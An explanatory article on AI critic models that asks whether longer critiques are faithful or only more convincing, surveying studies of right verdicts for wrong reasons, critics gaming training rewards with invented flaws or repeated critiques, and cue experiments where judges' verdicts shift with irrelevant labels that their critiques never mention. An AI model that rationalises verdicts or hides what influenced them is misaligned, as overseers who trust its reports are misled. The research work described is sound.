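# Longer AI critiques: are they more faithful, or only more convincing?

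## What a critic writes, and what it would mean for the writing to be faithful

An AI critic is a language model that assesses a piece of work, such as an essay, a computer program, a mathematical proof or another model's answer to a question. It produces a verdict and a critique. The verdict can be a score, a preference between two answers, or a label of "correct" or "incorrect". The critique is the written reasons for the verdict that readers see. Researchers also call critics judges, verifiers or generative reward models, depending mostly on what the critic is used for.

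Critics grade answers so that developers can compare models. This requires scoring very large numbers of answers, and Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) point out in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that human evaluation does not scale to that. Critics also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a second model to write proofs, using that score as its reward.

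Other critics help people review work that is too hard or too long to check alone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had model-written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that comments on code. It caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent around fifty minutes on each example. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025. They call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

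People who read an AI critique seldom check the work themselves. A long critique that goes through the work step by step looks like evidence that the critic checked it, but whether it is evidence depends on how the text relates to the computation that produced the verdict.

### Two texts, one verdict

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each new token by passing all the text so far through a large network, whose intermediate numbers are called activations. The model computes its verdict from these activations, so earlier text can affect the verdict only as input to the network.

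Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the trace is ordinary text, and the software uses a marker in the output to route it into a separate stream. OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, none of them visible to developers who use the models through OpenAI's interface. Anthropic returns a summary of the trace or, by default on many models, an empty field.

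A critic may produce two texts, a critique and a trace that the reader often cannot see. Either can be long, and either can misdescribe the verdict. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models exam questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words pointing to the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8%, neither text did. Young used a keyword search, which is a crude method, and the models were answering questions rather than reviewing anything. A long critique has more room to mention an influence than a short answer has, so the 55.4% may well not carry over to critiques. The 11.8% suggests a further problem, which is that even a reader with access to the trace may not find the influence there.

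### A proof with a gap in it

An invented example helps to keep the possible virtues of a critique apart. Someone submits a proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every odd whole number n:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
2. Those are three consecutive whole numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 3, and so is the product.
3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even.
4. The product is therefore a multiple of 4.
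5. A multiple of both 3 and 4 is a multiple of 24, which completes the proof.

The claim is true, but the proof is invalid because 12 is a multiple of both 3 and 4 but not of 24. A sound proof would add that one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. The critic returns "incorrect" and writes: "I checked steps 1 to 4 and they are correct. Step 5 does not follow, because a multiple of 3 and 4 need only be a multiple of 12."

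This critique looks about as good as a critique can be. Its verdict is accurate, meaning it matches the real state of the proof. But if the critic had returned the same verdict and blamed step 3 because n − 1 might be odd, the verdict would still be accurate even though the objection was false. This happens in practice. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked models to review hardware code. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset was faulty, but they blamed a legal piece of syntax and never mentioned the reset.

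Training can even encourage worthless critiques. A critic that only has to pick the better of two answers will often pick correctly after writing a worthless critique, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that training on the pick alone then reinforces that critique. Shao and colleagues saw the same problem in their first set-up, where the critic could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They added a second critic to grade the first one's critiques. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so critique quality and score accuracy can change independently. The grader used to measure this gain also supplied the training reward, so the gain is probably overstated.

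An objection in a critique is true if the work has the flaw it describes, whether or not that flaw influenced the verdict. An outsider can often tell whether an objection is true without knowing anything about the critic. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that is sufficient for a verifier to evaluate the claim. In the proof example, the witness is the number 12.

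Now suppose the critic writes the same critique but reaches its verdict differently. The submission carries the header "first-year student", the header alone tips the critic towards "incorrect", and the critic then looks for something to object to and finds step 5. Although every objection is true, the critique is unfaithful, because a critique is faithful only if its stated reasons produced the verdict. This critic would also have rejected a flawless proof under the same header, with different objections.

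Tapwal and colleagues call such explanations rationalised, meaning that they persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision. They also offer an equation for faithfulness, Pr(verdict | evidence, explanation) = Pr(verdict | evidence), which means that once the evidence is fixed, the explanation carries no further information about the verdict. This seems wrong as a definition, because it counts a blank critique as faithful and can count an honest one as unfaithful. If a critic accepts a proof on some runs and rejects it on others, an honest report of each run's reasons would predict that run's verdict, which violates the equation. They measure whether irrelevant labels shift the verdict or the explanation, rather than testing the equation directly, and that is more useful to know.

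A faithful critique isn't necessarily convincing. If the critic influenced by the header had written "Rejected because the author is a first-year student", the critique would be entirely faithful and would persuade nobody. A faithful critique can also be mistaken, as when a critic misapplies a rule and accurately reports how it applied it. A critique is persuasive when it raises a reader's confidence in the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. A critic could reject a repaired version of the proof with two fluent paragraphs about an "unjustified appeal to consecutive integers" and be persuasive while having none of the other three properties.

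Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from convincing ones, which they call "plausible". They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation isn't necessarily faithful just because it helps readers make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, since any explanation leaves something out, so they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is.

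### What "I checked steps 1 to 4" would have to mean

A reader can examine the objection to step 5, but the sentence about steps 1 to 4 is harder to assess. Those steps are correct, so a critic that worked through each one and a critic that skipped straight to step 5 would reach the same verdict and could write the same sentence. The two critics differ in what they would have done if one of those steps had been wrong.

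That gives a definition. A performed check is a stated check on which the verdict depends: had the checked item been wrong, the verdict would probably have changed. The example also shows why the comparison needs a clean starting point. With the gap in step 5 still there, the critic rejects the proof whatever happens in step 2. So first replace 24 by 12, in the claim and in step 5, which makes the proof valid. Call that version P. Then make P₂, a copy in which step 2 reads "n is odd, so n is a multiple of 3". The critic performs its check of step 2 to the extent that

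Pr(critic rejects P₂) − Pr(critic rejects P)

is large. Probabilities come in because the same critic can give different verdicts on different runs.

The subtraction matters because a critic that rejects everything will reject P₂ as well. Mahmud's reviewers saw matched pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, that shared a specification. GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the buggy modules but also 59% of the correct ones, a difference of 39 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected about 96% of the buggy modules and 2% of the correct ones, a difference of about 95 points. These figures are for whole modules, not single checks, but they suggest that a rejection alone is weak evidence that the reviewer examined the code.

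When work has several independent flaws, an objection to one of them may have produced the verdict even if fixing that flaw would not reverse it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied refusals under fixed rule systems, with language models writing the explanations. In one case a family applying for public housing had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact barred them. The model cited the assets, which was true and was one of the rules that fired, but a family that brought its assets under the limit would be refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems, when two or more such reasons applied, fixing any single one almost never reversed the decision. Similarly, if a proof has two fatal gaps, repairing the one the critic named would leave the verdict unchanged, even if the objection was faithful.

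The definition also doesn't specify how the critic does the checking. The check counts as performed even if the critic noticed the error in P₂ by remembering the standard proof rather than by working through the step. A check can also be performed more or less thoroughly, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect. A critic may catch "n is odd, so n is a multiple of 3" but miss a subtler error in the same place.

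A critic may write "I checked steps 1 to 4" after doing quite different things. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses "verification" only when the critic does its own work, such as re-deriving a rule or tracing code. A "shortcut" restates someone else's claim as if it were a check. In "frame inheritance", the critic accepts the framing of the work under review and checks against it, so it might confirm that step 4 follows from step 3 without asking whether a factor of 4 is enough for the claim. "Rationalisation" is a plausible derivation supporting the wrong verdict. One model in that study, gpt-oss, did its own work in some formats but took shortcuts when it saw the opening arguments of both the answering model and a critic, even on verdicts it got right.

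Critics may also perform checks they never mention. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not put into words.

### Four ways to be longer

A critique of the five-step proof could be thirty words long or a thousand. The extra words can do four different things, and whether they make the critique more faithful or only more convincing may depend on which of these they do.

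A critic can make a critique longer by raising more objections. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented bug. Their search procedure picks the critique with the highest quality score plus a constant times the number of passages it comments on, so a larger constant favors critiques with more objections. More objections may well mean more true ones, but adding them is less likely to improve faithfulness. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a proof, so a sixth objection can be true without having played any part in the verdict.

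The critic can also give more steps for each objection. It might write out that 3 × 4 = 12, then offer 12 as a number that breaks step 5. The added steps give the reader more to verify, and if they came before the verdict, they could also be the work that led to it. Mahmud tested tracing and order separately on three models. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by a point on average. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict, without asking for tracing, raised accuracy by 8 points, and doing both raised it by 11 to 16. Models that already reasoned at length changed little. For those models, the order on the page is a poor guide to whether the critique led to the verdict, since the critic may have already reached its verdict in a reasoning trace before writing the critique.

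A critique can also be longer because it uses more words per step. "Step 5 does not follow" can become "the inference in the fifth and final step of the argument does not follow from the statements that precede it". The claim is the same, so it is exactly as true and as faithful as before, though the fuller wording sometimes helps a reader follow it. The extra words can affect the verdict only if they come before it, because each extra token then gives the network another pass over the problem.

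Padding is text that adds no content, such as a restatement of the theorem, a compliment on the layout, or an assurance that the review was careful. If padding raises a reader's confidence, the cause is length bias, the tendency to rate longer text higher when the extra length adds nothing of value. Lines such as "Step 1: correct. Step 2: correct." are harder to classify. They are padding unless the critic performed those checks, and a reader can't tell from the text whether it did.

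## Right verdicts given for wrong reasons

Developers usually train critics on their verdicts, because verdicts are easier to mark right or wrong than critiques. The critic writes several critiques of the same case, each with a verdict, and each attempt earns 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. A common training algorithm then compares each attempt's reward with the group average and applies the result equally to every token in the attempt (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*). When an attempt ends in the right verdict, training therefore makes all of its text more likely, including any false objections.

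Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state the problem formally. If x is the case, v the critic's verdict and v* the correct one, the average reward is

Pr(v = v* | x)

and the critique does not appear in it. Two critics with the same chance of reaching the right verdict earn the same reward, however different their critiques are. Such a reward can still improve critiques indirectly, if writing a better critique first makes the right verdict more likely. But that pressure is weak when a critic can easily be right without a good critique.

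With only two possible verdicts, it's very easy. Suppose a critic has to pick the better of two answers. It finds the real flaw in the worse answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses. It will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time, and 0.2 / 0.8 = a quarter of its right verdicts will rest on no real reason. If it learns to find the flaw 70% of the time, its accuracy goes up only to 85%, so half of the improvement never reaches the reward. More generally, if the critic finds the flaw with probability p and otherwise guesses among k verdicts, the unfounded share of its right verdicts is

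(1 − p) / (1 − p + kp).

For a problem with a thousand plausible answers and the same p of 0.6, that is less than 0.1%.

When real critics find no flaw, they can often do better than guess. Suppose the tidier-looking answer is better 80% of the time. A critic that finds a real flaw in 60% of cases and relies on tidiness in the rest will be right 92% of the time, and about 35% of its right verdicts will rest on tidiness. A critic that judges only by tidiness will be right 80% of the time, so it would earn the same reward as a critic that finds real flaws in 60% of cases and guesses the rest.

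### How often the reasons are wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this gap on two tasks. In the first, models solved mathematics problems from MATH-500, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared their working with reference solutions. Right answers with invalid working were extremely rare. In the second, models picked the better of two answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human experts' preferences and their reasons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critique with the human one. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a small specialised critic. In one example, a critic and a human reviewer both preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The critic called both answers factually correct and chose the first for its structure, whereas the human chose it because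 the second contained historical errors.

Wang, Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of possible answers, as in the arithmetic above. That is probably most of the explanation, but the two cases also differ in other ways. The mathematics models were solving problems rather than criticising solutions, and a reference solution is a firmer standard than one reviewer's opinion. Even in mathematics, a critic that has to call a proof valid or invalid has only two possible answers.

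Their preference figures fit the find-or-guess picture surprisingly well. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the preferred answer in 82% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons, so right verdicts with flawed critiques made up about 21% of the total. The other 18% of verdicts were wrong, and almost all of those came with flawed critiques. So when its critique missed the human reasons, its verdict was right only about 54% of the time. The same rough calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 45% for RM-R1, so none of the three is far from the 50% expected from guessing.

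Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this measurement on only 49 critiques, which they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with up to 46 of the labels when it compared the critique with a human one, but with only 36 when it judged the critique directly. GPT-5 mini, judging directly, agreed with 24. So these models needed a human critique for comparison, and a critic can be marked wrong for giving a sound reason that the human left out. The 26% to 44% range may therefore be somewhat too high.

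A critic that reaches right verdicts for wrong reasons can do damage when it is used to train another model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two critics, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which picked the preferred answer 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on HelpSteer3. Among those right verdicts, the reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 59% of cases for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. Each critic then supplied the reward for training the same smaller model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This is probably because a model in training learns to produce whatever earns a good verdict, so a critic's preference for bullet points, which did little harm on the benchmark, lets the model earn reward without improving. The comparison covers only one pair of critics,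 though, and they differ in more than their reasons.

### Matching reasons one at a time

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team built a finer measurement in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into atomic reasons, each a single specific criticism such as "Response A omits the product name". GPT-5 discarded general remarks like "B is better overall". The team kept comparisons with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.37.

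The critic being tested lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. A second model, in a procedure the team calls MetaJudge, compares the two lists. It gives each human reason a score from 0 to 1 according to how fully one of the critic's reasons captures it. A vague complaint that doesn't locate the problem scores 0. Each of the critic's reasons can match at most one human reason, so a single broad objection can't collect credit for several. If S is the highest total that any such pairing gives, then

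rationale consistency = the average, over all comparisons, of S / (number of human reasons).

The team tested 19 models, and the best reached only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

In one case, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100. Response A offers four ads with hashtags. Three of them exceed 100 characters, and none mentions Tips. Response B puts its ads under the heading "Tips Ads (Under 100 Characters)" and keeps to the limit, but leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The experts preferred B. They criticized A for its missing product name, hashtags and length, and B for its missing message.

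Both models also preferred B. o3-mini's reasons included that B "explicitly formats the ads" as under 100 characters, that its emoji were appealing and that it labelled its options clearly. None of these matched a human reason. o3-mini had relied on the heading for the length. o3's reasons were that A broke the limit while B kept every option under it, that A never named Tips, and that B dropped the "in advance" wording but met the other constraints better. These matched three of the four human reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that o3 counted the characters.

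The scores seem fairly robust to the choice of matching model, since Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical results (R² = 0.983). It is harder to know how bad a score of 0.4 is, because the human list pools comments from several evaluators, and any one of them would probably miss some of the others' points. For a second test, on creative writing, the team had three people annotate each of 350 examples and discarded the 143 on which they disagreed. If people differ that often, a perfect score isn't a realistic target, and 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a critic's reasons are bad.

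### Why the list stops at five

The formula divides by the number of human reasons, not the number the critic gives, so an extra reason can raise the score but can't lower it. Suppose there are 20 specific complaints someone could make about a pair of answers, and the experts made four of them. A critic that lists five of the 20 at random will match one on average and score 0.25. A critic that lists all 20 will score 1 without having judged the answers any better. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore made every model give a list of the same length, such as its top five reasons.

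Wang, Wang and colleagues first trained a critic without such a limit, rewarding it for the share of human criticisms it recovered. It learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark performance fell while its training reward rose. They then switched to F1, which also counts the critic's unmatched points against it. In long training runs the critic learned to repeat identical critiques, so they had to instruct the matching model to check for repetition first.

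The Qwen team lifted its limit during training and used a score that depends on order. A matched reason at position k scores the fraction of the first k reasons that matched, and the total is again divided by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons and matches at positions 1 and 3, a critic gets (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. Ten irrelevant reasons at the front would cut this score sharply, but at the end they would not change it, so the critic has an incentive to put its best reasons first but none to keep the list short.

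A long critique can match more of what an expert would have said simply because it is long. Two newer benchmarks guard against a related problem, crediting a critic for complaining about the wrong thing. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the critic has to notice that a cited document has been replaced by a newer one. It gets credit only if it names the cited document and gives the replacement as the reason, and the benchmark also counts false alarms on correct answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) credits a critique only if it identifies the planted error. Calling the other answer "more accurate" or finding a different error counts as a miss.

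### What training does to critiques

The Qwen team and Lai et al. both trained critics with a reward for the verdict alone, and then with one that also required good reasons. Higher figures are better in the first two rows below and worse in the last two.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched, HelpSteer3 (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 25% | 21% | 37% |
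| Human reasons matched, creative writing (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Right verdicts with mismatched reasons, 14B model (Lai and colleagues) | 40% | 47% | 29% |
| Right verdicts with mismatched reasons, 8B model (Lai and colleagues) | 46% | 45% | 35% |

Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse in three of the four rows and left them about level in the other. Rewarding the reasons helped most on HelpSteer3, the dataset that supplied the training reasons, and improved creative writing by about one point over the untrained model. So the critic may have learned mainly what HelpSteer3's reviewers tend to mention.

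The Qwen team also had DeepSeek-R1 tag flaws in each reason. The flaw that changed most was one-sided praise, where the critic praises one answer without comparing it with the other. It rose from 18% of reasons to 62% under the verdict-only reward, and fell to 0.05% when the reward also covered the reasons. The team suggests that the verdict-only critic often picks a winner first and then praises it. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar drift in vocabulary. Their verdict-only critic used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and favoured words like "comprehensive" and "clear". The critic they trained on human critiques used 4,436 and favoured words like "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated". A verdict-only critic can easily write a long critique with words like "comprehensive" and "clear" that tells the reader very little.

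### Grading the objections to a proof

For mathematical proofs there is a firmer standard than matching a reviewer's opinions, because an expert can establish whether a flaw exists. Shao and colleagues used this to stop DeepSeekMath-V2's critic from earning reward for invented flaws. They call their method meta-verification, and it works as follows:

1. Mathematicians score a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a critic trains on those scores. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs, so a critic that always answers 0.5 never earns less than half the reward.
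2. The mathematicians then grade the critic's critiques, again as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. A second critic, the meta-verifier, trains to predict these grades. It sees the problem, the proof and the critique. If every flaw named in the critique is spurious, the grade should be 0, and if only some are, 0.5.
4. The first critic trains again, with the old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The right score with wholly invented flaws now earns nothing.

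This step raised the critiques' grades but left the accuracy of the scores unchanged. Judging whether a stated flaw is real is also easier than finding one, so the method was useful for labelling new proofs. For each proof, the system generated many critiques and kept an objection only if a majority of its meta-verifications upheld it. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

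Under its instructions, however, the meta-verifier ignores a large part of the critique, namely anything positive, whether or not it is reasonable. If a critique finds no errors in a proof that has obvious ones, the meta-verifier must accept that analysis. This is sensible because the score reward already penalises a critic for passing a bad proof. But in the invented example of the n³ − n proof, the grade would depend on the objection to step 5, and nobody would examine the claim "I checked steps 1 to 4". *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, uses a similar prompt to generate training text and excludes the same material.

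The critic's instructions make this worse. For steps that turn out to be correct, they tell the critic to "explain why you initially doubted their correctness" and why the steps are correct after all. The critic has to describe doubts even if it never had any, and the meta-verifier does not grade whether the description is true. This is likely to produce long critiques that report many checks that may never have happened.

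*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the gap between verdicts and reasons. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, separating fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the proofs. Each received one score for its verdict alone and another that also required its reasons to agree with the experts'. A model compared the reasons with the experts', and its judgments agreed with human assessment 96.7% of the time.

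GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but only 55.1% for the right reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Across the eleven models, the average drop was 12.3 points, or roughly a fifth of all correct rejections. The two-verdict problem therefore also occurs in mathematics, with models that reason at length before answering. These results are more relevant to long critiques than the preference studies are, because the critic in those studies often writes a paragraph or a short list.

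Each model's two scores were almost the same on valid proofs. A critique that accepts a valid proof has no error to locate, so requiring the right reasons adds little to the test. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the test mostly doesn't examine the part of a critique that approves of the work.

Kong and colleagues also found that rewarding reasons can improve verdicts. Their starting model rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs in a held-out set. Training it on verdicts alone raised that to 67.3%, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 72.1%. The set had only 94 proofs, so the two methods differed by only a handful of proofs. The Qwen team saw a larger effect on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, where its bigger critic scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% when rewarded for verdicts alone.

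### A true objection may have nothing to do with the verdict

Shao and colleagues say that meta-verification improves the "faithfulness" of the critic's issue identification, meaning that the issues really exist in the proof. A critique can raise real issues and still not be faithful in the sense used here. Checking whether a critique's reasons match human reasons has the same limitation. All these methods compare the critique with the work or with another critique, and none examines how the critic reached its verdict.

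In the advertisement example, the low-scoring critique may be faithful and the high-scoring one may not be. o3-mini scored 0 out of 4 because it cited the heading, the emoji and the labels. If those features led it to prefer B, its critique faithfully reported bad reasons. o3 scored 3 out of 4, but it could have relied on the same heading when it wrote that B keeps every option under 100. That statement is true whether or not o3 checked the ads themselves. Finding out would require lengthening B's ads past the limit, leaving the heading unchanged and seeing whether o3 still approved of their length. Wang, Liu and colleagues call cases like o3-mini's "deceptive alignment", but that term normally refers to a model that pretends to share its trainers' goals, and nothing in their experiment suggests pretence.

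The reference reasons may not be what led anyone to the verdict either. A human expert can prefer an answer on first reading and work out why afterwards. In Lai and colleagues' study, two of the three datasets had labels but no reasons, so Gemini 3 Pro received the correct verdict and wrote an explanation to fit it. A critic trained to match such explanations learns to write good justifications for a known answer. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether reasons matched, and it did best of all the models tested, with mismatched reasons in only 5.6% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3. Some of that lead probably comes from familiarity with its own reasons.

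Sun and colleagues object to reference reasons on other grounds. A critique can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and make unsupported claims. They ask instead whether a critique's claims are sound, cover the important issues and are enough to support the verdict. They judge the last of these by the worst case consistent with the critique. Suppose accuracy and clarity count equally, and each is scored from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). A critique establishes that A is more accurate by at least 0.4 but doesn't mention clarity. In the worst case, B is much clearer and the total is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3, so the critique doesn't support choosing A. Another sentence establishing that the answers are equally clear would raise the worst case to 0.2, which is enough to support choosing A.

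Here a longer critique is a better argument for the verdict. But the score would be the same whether the critic compared the two answers for clarity before deciding or added the sentence afterwards to complete the case.

True objections are some evidence of faithfulness. A critic that names a specific, well-hidden flaw must have detected it at some point, so the flaw could have influenced the verdict. A critic that offers only "more comprehensive" gives no sign of having found anything. The gains in verdict accuracy from rewarding reasons also fit the idea that better reasons lead to better verdicts. But they fit equally well with the idea that the written reasons play no part in the verdicts. The same network produces both, so training it to recognise what experts object to could improve its verdicts either way.

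A critic's verdict may not follow from the reasons it gives. When the Qwen team rewarded a critic for its reasons but not for its verdict, it began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with the reasons it had just written.

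## Influences on the verdict that the critique leaves out

Comparing a critique with the work can show whether the critique's objections are true, but not what influenced the verdict. To find that out, researchers add an irrelevant label, or cue, such as "written by an expert" to the otherwise unchanged work and see whether the verdict changes. They then count how often the critique mentions the cue. If the verdict changes with the cue but the critique mentions only clarity and accuracy, the critique has left out something that affected the verdict.

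### Cues in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features such as an expert's suggested answer to questions for language models. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran the test on multiple-choice questions. One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The procedure is:

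1. The model answers without a cue and correctly picks A, Mississippian.
2. It gets the same question with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and sometimes switches to B, Hohokam.
3. For the switched answers only, a second model reads the reasoning and decides whether it describes the professor's influence. Repeating the cue's text isn't enough.

The cues generally changed the reasoning models' answers 10% to 30% of the time. Models change 1% to 5% of their answers regardless of the cues, through randomness or sensitivity to wording.

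DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of the switched cases. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, did so in 7%. R1's rate depended heavily on the cue. It was 25% when a black square marked the suggested option. When a user only asked "Are you sure?", the rate was near 0% for every model.

Chua and Evans also suggest why ordinary models do so badly. They had GPT-4o score responses as a grader does in training, and it strongly preferred those that didn't mention the cue. A critic trained to score well with such a grader would probably learn to leave out the cue too, because "I marked this down because a first-year student wrote it" looks like a bad critique.

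Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answers and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and that the traces that left out the hint tended to be longer. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models in 41,832 runs and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young used more explicit hints and different grading criteria, and may have tested a different version of R1.

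The choice of grader alone can make a large difference. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A keyword search found acknowledgment in 74.4% of them, the same search backed up by a panel of three models found it in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%. For the professor hint, the search and panel together found it in 97.3% of traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. The keyword search accepted any trace that referred to the professor's opinion, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on it. R1's 59%, 39% and 74.8% may therefore reflect the tests as much as the model. Comparisons within one study, like 59% against 7%, are safer.

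Models acknowledged social pressure least often. By Sonnet's count, they acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. A critic that rejects a draft and then reviews the revision faces similar pressure if it can still see its earlier verdict.

Whether a model discloses a cue's influence also depends on where the cue appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, planted a user's preference, such as a political leaning, and checked whether the reasoning trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a retrieved email. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference appeared in the tool result, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated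 it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it explicitly. More reasoning effort raised disclosure in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, but other models showed no consistent gain.

These models were answering exam questions, not reviewing work. A critic that reviews code often learns the author's name, the project's history and other reviewers' comments through tools, so the exam-question results may overstate how often its trace would mention them.

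### Judges that prefer the newer answer

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the method to critics. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the better response in each of 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions (from the ELI5 dataset) and 100 pairs of short stories (from LitBench). In one condition, they labelled the first response as dating from 2025 and the second as dating from 1950. In the other, they swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

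On the factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first response in 72 of 100 pairs when its label said 2025 and in 42 when its label said 1950. That gives a verdict shift rate of

Pr(first chosen | new, old) − Pr(first chosen | old, new) = 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30.

The paper defines this rate as the share of verdicts that flip but calculates the net change, in which a flip towards the older label cancels one towards the newer. So at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed with the labels. The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of critiques that mention the label, was zero for both judges in every condition.

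Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended this to six judges and six kinds of label, again with 100 pairs per condition. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical in the two papers, probably because they share runs, so they shouldn't count as a replication. The results for stories, with shifts in percentage points, include:

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Critiques mentioning the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Critiques mentioning education |
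|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two stories changed with the dates in at least 71 of 100 pairs, and its critiques never mentioned the dates. Labels saying whether a human or a language model wrote the story also shifted verdicts, by 45 points for Gemma, and almost no critique mentioned these labels. Gender labels had little effect. With only 100 pairs, shifts of a few points could be chance, but most shifts in the table are too large to be.

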